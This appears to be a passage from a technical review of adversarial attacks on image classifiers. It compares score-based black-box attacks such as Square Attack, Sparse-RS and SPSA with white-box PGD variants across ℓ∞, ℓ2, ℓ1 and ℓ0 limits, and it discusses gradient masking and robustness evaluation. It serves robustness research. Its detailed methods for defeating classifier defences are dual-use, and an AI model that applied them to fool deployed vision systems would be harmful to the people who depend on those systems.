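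Adjusting λ matters on ImageNet, where networks are less alike. Within 1,000 queries against Inception v3, P-BO succeeded on 60.8% of images with λ fixed at 1 and on 91.4% with an adjustable λ. Ordinary BO succeeded on 89.2%.

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255, again with at most 1,000 queries. They always used another adversarially trained classifier as the surrogate, because a normally trained one helps little against such defences.

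| Attack | Uses a surrogate | Rice | TRADES | Rebuffi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | no | 9.2% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Square Attack | no | 13.2% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| NATTACK | no | 18.7% | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| BO | no | 26.1% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| P-RGF | yes | 23.4% | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| P-BO | yes | 36.2% | 33.9% | 27.2% |

Croce and Hein's results for APGD-T, a strong white-box attack, correspond to success rates of about 37.4% on Rice's classifier and 37.5% on TRADES. If Cheng and colleagues attacked the same versions of these classifiers, P-BO came within 1 to 4 percentage points of those rates using at most 1,000 queries.

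The table's 15.0% success rate for Square Attack looks too low. Yatsura and colleagues' results on TRADES at 1,000 queries convert to about 21% for either hand-made schedule and 25% for Meta Square Attack. Ordinary BO, at 23.7%, therefore improves on other surrogate-free attacks by less than it appears from the table.

P-BO's successful attacks took a median of 11 queries on each of the three classifiers, and the first ten queries were random images used to start its statistical model. At least half of its successes therefore came by the first query that the model chose, when the attacker had learned very little about the target. On those images P-BO worked much like a transfer attack, and its small gap to APGD-T is mostly due to how similar adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers are to one another.

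## How does the gap change with the norm?

Square Attack falls further behind white-box attacks under an ℓ2 perturbation limit than under an ℓ∞ limit. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, it causes about three quarters as many misclassifications as APGD-T under ℓ∞, but at most about half as many under ℓ2. The gap is also wide under ℓ1. Under ℓ0, which limits how many pixels or pixel values the attacker may change, a score-based attack has beaten most of the white-box attacks tested alongside it.

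### The same code library under ℓ∞ and ℓ2

The AutoAttack test by Croce and Hein includes four classifiers from the same public code library, by Engstrom and colleagues. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one classifier was trained for ℓ∞ robustness and one for ℓ2. Each attack had the same budget on all four, which for Square Attack was 5,000 queries per image.

| Dataset and limit | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | Square Attack | Gap to APGD-T |
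|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.03 | 51.72 | 49.32 | 58.12 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.83 | 69.62 | 69.24 | 80.92 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 55.3 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 46.6 | 18.3 |

In percentage points, the norm seems to matter only a little. The gap widens by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and narrows by 0.8 on ImageNet. But APGD-T breaks fewer images under ℓ2, so the number Square Attack breaks as a share of APGD-T's is again more informative:

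- CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: (87.03 − 58.12) / (87.03 − 49.32) = 28.91 / 37.71 = 77%
- CIFAR-10, ℓ2: (90.83 − 80.92) / (90.83 − 69.24) = 9.91 / 21.59 = 46%
- ImageNet, ℓ∞: (63.4 − 46.8) / (63.4 − 27.7) = 16.6 / 35.7 = 46%
- ImageNet, ℓ2: (55.3 − 46.6) / (55.3 − 28.3) = 8.7 / 27.0 = 32%

Relative to APGD-T, Square Attack does much worse under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ on both datasets. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Square Attack broke 166 to APGD-T's 357 under ℓ∞ (46% as many), and 87 to 270 under ℓ2 (32%). With a sample this small, the 0.8-point difference between the two gaps in success rate could easily be chance, but the drop from 46% to 32% is probably too large for that.

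The two limits are not equally strict, however. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 2.3/255. APGD-T fools the ℓ2 classifier on 24% of the images that classifier gets right without an attack, compared with 43% for the ℓ∞ classifier. On Inception v3, a tighter limit hurt score-based attacks more than PGD, so some of the drop from 77% to 46% may come from the stricter limit and not from the norm.

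The difference in APGD-T's success rate between the two norms probably doesn't explain most of the drop in Square Attack's share from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Croce and Hein also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, where APGD-T's success rate was 33%, and Square Attack still broke 71% as many images as APGD-T. On ImageNet, APGD-T's success rates are closer together (56% under ℓ∞ and 49% under ℓ2), but Square Attack's share still falls.

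Each pair also has just one classifier per norm, so a quirk of one network could look like an effect of the norm. CIFAR-10, unlike ImageNet, has four more ℓ2 classifiers to check against. Across all five, Square Attack breaks 44% to 50% as many images as APGD-T, a gap of 10.2 to 11.7 points.

The choice of white-box loss matters less under ℓ2, where APGD-CE came within 0.1 to 1.8 points of APGD-T on the five CIFAR-10 classifiers. The gap to APGD-CE for the Engstrom pair therefore nearly doubles with the change to ℓ2, from 6.4 points to 11.3.

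### Why an ℓ2 limit is harder to search

Searching the corners of the ball suits ℓ∞ because the norm limits each pixel value separately. Changing one value by ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change, and the attacker only has to choose a sign for each.

Under ℓ2, all pixel values share one perturbation budget, so the best perturbation depends on the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. PGD gets both from one backward pass, but a score-based attack has to find by trial which parts of the image should get more of the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the corner-search attacks are not straightforward to adapt to ℓ2. Their own ℓ2 attack moves perturbation from one window to another.

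A small calculation shows the cost of such a move. Suppose the perturbation in the receiving window grows from length 0.3 to 0.5, while the other window's drops from 0.4 to zero. Let G₁ and G₂ be the amounts by which the loss rises per unit of length in the receiving window and the other one. The move helps only if

0.5 G₁ > 0.3 G₁ + 0.4 G₂,

which means that G₁ must be more than twice G₂. Many moves that would help if they were free therefore fail. This assumes a linear loss and a new pattern that points as well along the gradient as the old one, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it.

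Tuning might also contribute. Croce and Hein started with squares covering 80% of the image under both norms, and on ImageNet the windows only shrank from 200 pixels wide to 25 within 5,000 queries. A schedule designed for ℓ2 might recover some of the loss, but the AutoAttack test didn't include one.

### ℓ1: a better PGD and a wider gap

An ℓ1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation in a few large changes. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) adapted both APGD and Square Attack to this norm. They had to account for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which matters much less under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

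Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an ℓ1 attack at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 12 has to spread its perturbation over many values to use the full limit. Without this constraint, the steepest ℓ1 step would change only the value with the largest gradient. A value drawn at random between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so the attack should change about 24 values. The exact calculation in *Mind the Box* gives 24.7.

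Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the values to the valid range, which leaves part of the perturbation limit unused. For example, suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, the limit is 0.4, and a gradient step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.4. Projecting onto the ball raises the first value by the whole 0.4, to 1.3, and clipping then cuts it to 1.0, so the attack uses only 0.1 of the limit. Projecting onto the ball and the valid range together raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, which uses the full limit.

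ℓ1-APGD uses this exact projection. It begins by changing a fifth of all pixel values per step and moves to sparser steps as the search goes on. The version in the main tests spends 30% of its iterations in a ball three times too large, 30% in one twice too large, and the remaining 40% in the correct ball.

Square Attack needed a similar fix because clipping worked badly under ℓ1. Croce and Hein scaled each proposed square up by a factor of three and then applied the exact projection. The table shows part of their comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 12. APGD-CE and SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD, ran for 100 iterations, and Square Attack had 5,000 queries. Each row is labelled with the first author of the classifier's paper and the norms the classifier was trained for.

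| Classifier | Clean | SLIDE | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Gap to APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce: ℓ1 | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 10.5 |
| Madaan: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 8.1 |
| Maini: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, "AVG" version | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 18.0 |
| Engstrom: ℓ2 | 91.5 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 52.7 | 22.5 |
| Rice: ℓ2 | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 50.3 | 23.2 |
| Carmon: ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 21.4 |
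| Engstrom: ℓ∞ | 88.7 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| Xiao: ℓ∞, masks its gradients | 79.4 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 20.2 | −21.2 |

Square Attack is weaker than APGD-CE on all eleven classifiers other than Xiao's, by 17.8 points on average. The average gap to SLIDE is 12.2 points, so improving PGD widened the measured gap by 5.6 points. The average gap grows to 21.2 points with more white-box computation, using five restarts each of the cross-entropy and targeted versions of ℓ1-APGD.

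The widest gaps are on classifiers not trained against ℓ1 attacks, where many more images can be broken. On the classifier trained only for ℓ1, Square Attack broke 59% as many images as APGD-CE, a share between those for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. On the three classifiers trained for all three norms (two of them in the table), the share ranged from 47% to 70%. These results vary too much to rank ℓ1 against the other norms.

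The gap was much larger before this version of Square Attack existed. On Engstrom's ℓ2 classifier, the Pointwise Attack, an older gradient-free method, left robust accuracy at 71.7%. ZO-ADMM, given the same 5,000 queries as Square Attack, left it at 89.8%. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial images but could not shrink their perturbations below the limit within those queries.

### ℓ0: random search against white-box attacks

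Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker can set each changed value anywhere from 0 to 1. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a limit of k pixels, each with three colour values, from a limit of k individual colour values, called features. Changing 50 pixels can alter 150 features, so results for the two can't be compared directly.

Sparse-RS is related to Square Attack. For a limit of k pixels, it picks k at random and sets each to one of the eight colours in which every channel is 0 or 1. At each query it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, recolours the same number of new ones in the same way, and keeps the swap if the margin falls. With k = 50 on ImageNet, it starts by swapping seven or eight pixels at a time and ends by swapping one.

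Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two standard ImageNet networks with 500 images, and on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Sparse-RS was allowed 10,000 queries. PGD₀, a version of PGD that projects onto the ℓ0 ball, ran for 2,000 iterations on ImageNet, and the white-box attacks PDPGD and FMN ran for 1,000 each. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from the published error rates, and shows the strongest white-box attack in each setting.

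| Classifier | Limit | Best white-box attack | Sparse-RS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN, ImageNet | 50 pixels | 13.0% (PGD₀) | 1.8% | −11.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 pixels | 18.8% (PGD₀) | 4.2% | −14.6 |
| VGG-16-BN, ImageNet | 50 features | 10.4% (PDPGD) | 7.2% | −3.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 features | 12.8% (PDPGD) | 11.2% | −1.6 |
| ResNet-18 trained for ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 24 pixels | 31.3% (PGD₀) | 14.3% | −17.0 |
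| ResNet-18 trained for ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 24 pixels | 27.3% (PGD₀) | 19.0% | −8.3 |
| ResNet-18 trained for ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 24 features | 47.1% (FMN) | 36.6% | −10.5 |
| ResNet-18 trained for ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 24 features | 71.8% (FMN) | 61.7% | −10.1 |

The score-based attack is stronger in every row, although a lead of 1.6 points on 500 images could be due to chance. The white-box attacks date from 2021 or earlier, so the table doesn't show whether a newer one would close the gap.

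Gradients still help when the attack method is held fixed. When Croce and colleagues ran PGD₀ at 50 pixels with gradients estimated from scores, robust accuracy was 38.6% on VGG-16-BN and 48.2% on ResNet-50. With true gradients it was 13.0% and 18.8%, or 26 to 29 points lower. Random search, which uses no gradients, lowered robust accuracy even more than PGD₀ with true gradients did.

Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's weakness to the shape of the ℓ0 ball. PGD moves an image gradually through a continuous set, but an ℓ0 attacker has to choose which 50 of 50,176 pixels to change. A gradient also describes the effect of a small change, while ℓ0 attacks often move a value most of the way from 0 to 1.

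Random search doesn't need the best set of pixels, only a good one. Croce and colleagues prove a bound for a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the attacker swaps one input per query, the expected number of queries needed to find k inputs that are all among the m most useful is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

For a linear model with d = 150,528, the number of values in an ImageNet picture, finding 50 inputs that all rank in the top 10% takes fewer than 3,000 queries, compared with about 150,000 to measure every input separately. Neural networks are not linear, so this bound is only a guide, but the attack used even fewer queries on ImageNet. At 50 pixels, the capped average was 737 queries on VGG-16-BN and 1,176 on ResNet-50.

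White-box attacks succeed more often than score-based attacks in some sparse settings. In targeted attacks with 150 features, PDPGD succeeded on 92.8% of images on VGG-16-BN and 94.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS with 100,000 queries. But in pixel space, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6%, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD₀.

Gradients also help when the changed pixels must form a patch. The attacker chooses one location for the patch and can optimise its contents continuously, much as in an ℓ∞ attack with a very large ε. Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS, their random search for patches, with LOAP, a white-box attack that uses PGD.

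| Patch attack | Network | LOAP, white-box | Patch-RS | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 20 × 20 pixels, 10,000 queries | VGG-16-BN | 98.3% | 87.8% | 10.5 points |
| Untargeted, 20 × 20 pixels, 10,000 queries | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 79.5% | 2.7 points |
| Targeted, 40 × 40 pixels, 50,000 queries | VGG-16-BN | 99.4% | 72.7% | 26.7 points |
| Targeted, 40 × 40 pixels, 50,000 queries | ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 55.6% | 39.2 points |

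### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks don't limit pixel changes and instead try to keep the image looking natural. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, do this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. They convert the clean image back into the noisier form it would have had five steps before the end, then run those five steps again. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based attack alters the model's compressed version of the image. The attack limits the size of each alteration but not the resulting change in pixels.

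The strongest version reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from 83.2% on clean images to 5.5%. It allowed up to 725 queries per image, with 120 for each of the six rounds of attack and one more at each denoising step. The extra query finds the class that the network currently ranks second, and the generator then steers the image towards that class. Without this steering, accuracy was 9.6% after at most 720 queries.

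The ranking of score-based attacks also changes in the generator's compressed space. On eleven networks outside the adversarially trained group, ZOsignSGD, which estimates a gradient and uses only its signs, left 12.1% accuracy without steering, compared with 24.1% for Square Attack with the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues found that attacks changing the whole representation at once did better there than attacks changing small parts of it.

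The 5.5% can't be compared with a robust accuracy under PGD, because steering has no ℓp limit to guarantee that the altered image stays close to the original. Steering towards another class can add features of that class, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the network's new answer might sometimes be reasonable. In their measurements, steering raised FID, an image quality score where lower is better, from 59.2 to 67.8. But FID compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, so it doesn't check whether each picture still shows its original object.

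On the adversarially trained networks, Chen and colleagues compared their attack only with transfer attacks, the best of which left 16.5% accuracy. To measure the gap without a norm limit, they would need a white-box attack that uses the classifier's true gradients in the same denoising process, and people to judge whether the original labels still fit.

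## When does a score-based attack beat PGD?

Score-based attacks have also beaten white-box ones outside the sparse setting. Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and Square Attack left a lower robust accuracy than APGD-CE on 16 of them. Those 16 were all nine MNIST classifiers and seven of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. APGD-T did better than Square Attack on six of those seven, so PGD's weakness there came mostly from its loss, not its use of gradients. On MNIST, Square Attack also beat APGD-T on eight classifiers and tied on one.

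### How a classifier can hide its gradients

The usual explanation for such reversals is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on masking that followed from their design, which took three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the classifier is not differentiable or is numerically unstable.
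- Stochastic gradients come from classifiers with random parts, so one gradient describes only one random version.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans up each image before the network classifies it.

Zero gradients can stop PGD without stopping every score-based attack. Suppose a network's first step replaces each pixel value v with max(0, v − 0.3). A black pixel has no effect on the scores until it rises above 0.3, so its gradient is zero and PGD's gradient steps leave it unchanged. A score-based attack that estimates the gradient from tiny pixel changes also gets zero, because the scores are the same for every query. But raising a whole block of pixels to 0.5 in one query reveals whether the scores respond.

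A score-based attack gets past gradient masking only if its trial changes are large enough. Square Attack's changes are large enough because each ℓ∞ proposal tries to shift a whole square by 2ε. The attack also uses only the sign of the change in margin, so multiplying every score by 100 would not change which squares it keeps.

A white-box attacker can often get past masking as well, by repairing the gradient. If a defence passes each image through a clean-up step g before the network f, and g changes the image only slightly, then Athalye and colleagues treat g as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient:

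∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The forward pass still uses the real g. For random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random versions. These and similar repairs broke six of the seven masked defences completely and one partially.

Score-based and gradient attacks were almost equally effective against PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to move each image towards those seen in training. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues could not usefully run a gradient attack through the defence's clean-up loop, so they used the score-based attack SPSA in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). SPSA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% at ε = 8/255, compared with 75% under the best transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient and reduced accuracy to 9% at almost the same ε.

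SPSA also cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network that JPEG-compresses its input to 0% at ε = 2/255, while transferred PGD examples left it at 15%. Both tests compared SPSA with a transfer attack, so they show that SPSA can get past gradient masking but don't measure its lead over PGD run directly on the defended network.

### Reversals that depend on PGD's loss

The next table covers four CIFAR-10 classifiers on which Square Attack beat APGD-CE. It also includes results for PGD with the CW loss, run with 100 steps and five restarts. Each classifier is named after the first author of its paper. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for Pang's classifiers and 0.031 for the others.

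| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | PGD, CW loss | APGD-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang: replacement for cross-entropy in training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| Pang: the same, with adversarial training | 80.89 | 57.07 | 44.41 | 43.50 | 49.73 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 40.28 | 41.16 | 47.99 |
| Xiao: unusual activation function | 79.28 | 39.99 | 35.53 | 32.34 | 20.44 |

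Square Attack beat APGD-CE by the largest margin in the test on Pang's first classifier, where it left robust accuracy 54 points lower, so the cross-entropy result was badly wrong. But Square Attack's result was still 36 points too high, since APGD-T broke every image. Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss in ordinary PGD lowered robust accuracy to about half a percent.

Croce and Hein divided the scores of Atzmon's classifier by up to 1,000 to restore its gradients. Without that division, all six versions of cross-entropy PGD they tried, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, left exactly 78.94% robust accuracy, as did restarted APGD-CE. If nearly every gradient entry is zero, the step size hardly matters, and most of these attacks' few successes probably came from their random starting points.

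The other three CIFAR-10 reversals occurred on classifiers with high clean accuracy, and a larger step removed them. The figures below are for cross-entropy PGD with 100 steps and five restarts.

| Classifier | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79 | 57.31 | 59.12 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.42 | 62.52 | 66.88 |
| Wang and Zhang, model 2 | 69.10 | 61.03 | 66.77 |

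Croce and Hein describe PGD with such a large step as an informed random search. Each step can cross the whole ball, so the attacker tries distant points instead of following a misleading gradient. The large step made PGD weaker on most other classifiers. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, it raised robust accuracy from 44.83% to 46.46%.

### A classifier that jumps

Square Attack beat every white-box attack in AutoAttack on only one CIFAR-10 classifier, Xiao's. This network uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the scores jump. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, and the jumps may matter more.

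Changing the loss made little difference here. With a step of ε/4, robust accuracy under PGD was 36.03% with cross-entropy, 35.53% with the CW loss and 36.33% with the DLR loss. Restarted APGD lowered this to between 31% and 32.4%, depending on the loss. FAB-T broke no images.

With 5,000 queries, Square Attack reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave it 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%, so part of the classifier's apparent robustness to Square Attack came from the small query budget.

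### The nine MNIST classifiers

The pattern is more regular for the MNIST classifiers. Croce and Hein attacked each one on the whole test set at ℓ∞ ε = 0.3, with the same settings as on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | Gap to APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: trained for certificates | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | −0.91 |
| Gowal: trained for certificates | 98.34 | 94.79 | 93.93 | 97.03 | 92.88 | −1.05 |
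| TRADES | 99.48 | 93.60 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 | −0.61 |
| Ding | 98.95 | 94.58 | 94.62 | 95.37 | 91.42 | −3.20 |
| Atzmon | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | −3.30 |
| Mądry | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | −2.01 |
| Jang | 98.47 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | −5.56 |
| Wong | 98.50 | 86.68 | 86.34 | 88.28 | 83.07 | −3.27 |
| Taghanaki | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

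With robust accuracies around 90%, gaps of a few points are large relative to the number of images that any attack broke. On Jang's classifier, Square Attack broke 1,047 images and APGD-T broke 491. The white-box attacks broke hardly any images that Square Attack missed. Adding all three to Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.16 points on any of the nine classifiers.

Chance in the random search doesn't explain Square Attack's lead. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on the Mądry MNIST classifier with 1,000 images, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across ten random seeds.

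Some of the gap depends on the white-box attack's optimiser. On Wong's classifier, with five restarts and cross-entropy loss, plain PGD with a step of ε/4 left 87.40% robust accuracy. Adding momentum lowered this to 86.30%, and APGD lowered it to 84.74%. Improving the optimiser while keeping the same loss cut Square Attack's lead from 4.3 points to 1.7.

Restarts also matter more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Going from one run of APGD-CE to five lowered robust accuracy by 1.17 points on the Mądry MNIST classifier, from 90.57% to 89.40%, but by only 0.19 points on the Mądry CIFAR-10 classifier. This suggests that a single run on MNIST often stops at a poor local maximum of the loss. With enough computation, white-box attackers had already lowered robust accuracy on the MNIST classifier to 88.13%, slightly lower than Square Attack did with many restarts.

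The size of the ball is a likely reason for the difference between the datasets. An ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, so the gradient at one point in the ball is less useful for predicting the loss on the other side. But size can't be the only reason, because the reversal varies from 0.6 to 5.6 points among classifiers attacked at the same ε. On Jang's classifier, five restarts of APGD still left accuracy at about 92%, whichever loss Croce and Hein used.

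The only tie was on Taghanaki's classifier, where Square Attack and PGD with the CW loss both succeeded on every image at ε = 0.3. APGD-CE left it with 30.50% robust accuracy.

### ℓ2 attacks on an ℓ∞-trained classifier

The reversal on the Mądry MNIST classifier is much larger under ℓ2 limits than under ℓ∞ limits. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under ℓ2 limits, giving each score-based attack 10,000 queries and running PGD with 1, 10 and 100 random restarts. The table gives robust accuracy.

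| Attack | ℓ2 ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 restart | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, one run of Square Attack left 2.4% robust accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0%. At ε = 2.0, the gap was 43 points in Square Attack's favor. Robust accuracy under PGD was still falling steeply with more restarts, so even 100 were not enough.

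Training against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 rewards a network for ignoring small changes to individual pixels, as the made-up network with the 0.3 threshold would. Such a network has little gradient for changes that small. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2.5 can raise 25 pixels by 0.5 each, well beyond the changes the network learned to ignore. But the attacker has to find out which pixels to raise, and the gradient at the original image may not help.

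SignHunter did far worse than PGD on this classifier, although it is also score-based. Its ℓ2 version searches only the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε/√d, which fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 lets SignHunter change each pixel by only 2.5/√784 ≈ 0.09. The classifier had been trained to withstand changes more than three times as large.

### Logit pairing, logit squeezing and averaging

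Logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to pairs of images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Earlier work had broken both defences with PGD, but needed up to 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same networks with a single run of Square Attack, using at most 20,000 queries per image.

| Defence and dataset | ℓ∞ ε | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
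|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

Square Attack beat a single run of PGD on all four networks, by 56 and 68 points on MNIST, but it beat PGD with many restarts on only one. These networks therefore have useful gradients, but only from some starting points, and a PGD attacker may have to try thousands. On MNIST, Square Attack took far less computation than PGD with many restarts, since its 20,000 queries took about as much computation as 10,000 PGD steps, or one step per restart.

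The reversal was even larger on a defence called post-averaging, which averages a network's output over points sampled on spheres around the image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 88.4% when measured with PGD and 15.8% with Square Attack. On ImageNet, PGD reduced accuracy only from a clean 77.3% to 76.1%, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.4%. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't test whether averaging gradients over the random points, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for random defences, would have closed the gap.

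### SPSA as a check on PGD

Defence papers have used score-based attacks to check for gradient masking, and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers have generally passed. Uesato and colleagues worried that adversarial training might cause masking even in a network with no special component that produces it. They chose SPSA because it measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, which may be more informative than a gradient if the loss surface is bumpy. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

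*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a classifier trained with extra unlabelled images. SPSA ran for 40 iterations with a batch size of 8,192, or at least 327,680 queries for each image that stayed correctly classified. The classifier's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under untargeted PGD. The two attacks usually reached similar margin values, and SPSA rarely did better.

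The paper reasonably took this as evidence against gradient masking, but it doesn't show that PGD's 61.1% was accurate. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-T lowered accuracy to 56.27% on what appears to be the same classifier. SPSA and untargeted PGD both tried to lower the margin without aiming at particular classes, and they apparently missed many of the same images, so SPSA couldn't reveal PGD's errors on those images.

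### The rule, and how it fares on MNIST

Athalye and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues in their guidelines, say that a defence is probably masking its gradients if black-box attacks beat white-box ones.

Every attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so if a score-based attack lowers accuracy further than PGD does, the PGD result is too high by at least the difference, whatever the cause. Uesato and colleagues call the full gap between an attack's result and the true value the classifier's obscurity to that attack. Such a reversal proves that the PGD evaluation is faulty, but not that the classifier has little robustness or that gradient masking caused the error.

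The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues passes the rule on CIFAR-10, where APGD-T clearly beats Square Attack, but fails it on MNIST by 2.01 points. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the method does not obscure gradients, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10, because they used the larger dataset when a defence also covered MNIST. The MNIST classifier still keeps about 88% robust accuracy under every attack tried at ε = 0.3, so the failure reveals a small error in the white-box result, not a broken defence.

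Certificates for Zhang's MNIST classifier prove that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. APGD-T's estimate of 94.88% was therefore 0.9 to 1.6 points too high. Square Attack beat APGD-T by 0.91 points, which triggers the rule even though the classifier is provably robust.

Attacks on networks with no defence can also trigger the rule, as Sparse-RS did under an ℓ0 limit. A weak baseline can trigger it too, as when the Parsimonious attack narrowly beat 20-step PGD.

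When a score-based attack beats PGD, the size of the gap is a better guide to the cause than its existence, but the only way to find the cause is to change the white-box attack. A new loss removed the gap on Pang's classifiers, a larger step removed it on Zhang and Wang's, and more restarts narrowed it on most of the MNIST classifiers. None of these changes removed it on Xiao's network, whose scores are discontinuous.

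The rule also misses serious errors. On Wang and Zhang's first classifier, cross-entropy PGD beat Square Attack, which is the expected order, but APGD-T showed that PGD's result was at least 27 points too high. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs that don't depend on a score-based attack:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
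- random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger ε does not raise the success rate.

They caution that even the full list may not catch every case of masking.

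## Which defences widen the gap without stopping PGD?

Some defences stop most score-based attacks but leave PGD about as strong as before. Gradient masking does the reverse.

Square Attack decides whether to keep each change by comparing the margins before and after it. Late in a search, the two margins may differ very little, so adding a little noise to the scores or slightly reshaping them can make the attack keep bad changes and discard good ones. PGD doesn't need this comparison because it computes its direction from the model's weights.

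These defences also pass the usual check for a faulty white-box evaluation, because the score-based attack comes out weaker than PGD, as it should.

### Randomised classifiers in the AutoAttack test

Besides the 49 deterministic classifiers, Croce and Hein attacked several whose scores for the same image vary between runs. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, with accuracies in percent. En5RN, by Wang and colleagues, is an ensemble of noisy networks. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM to label images and to model what images look like.

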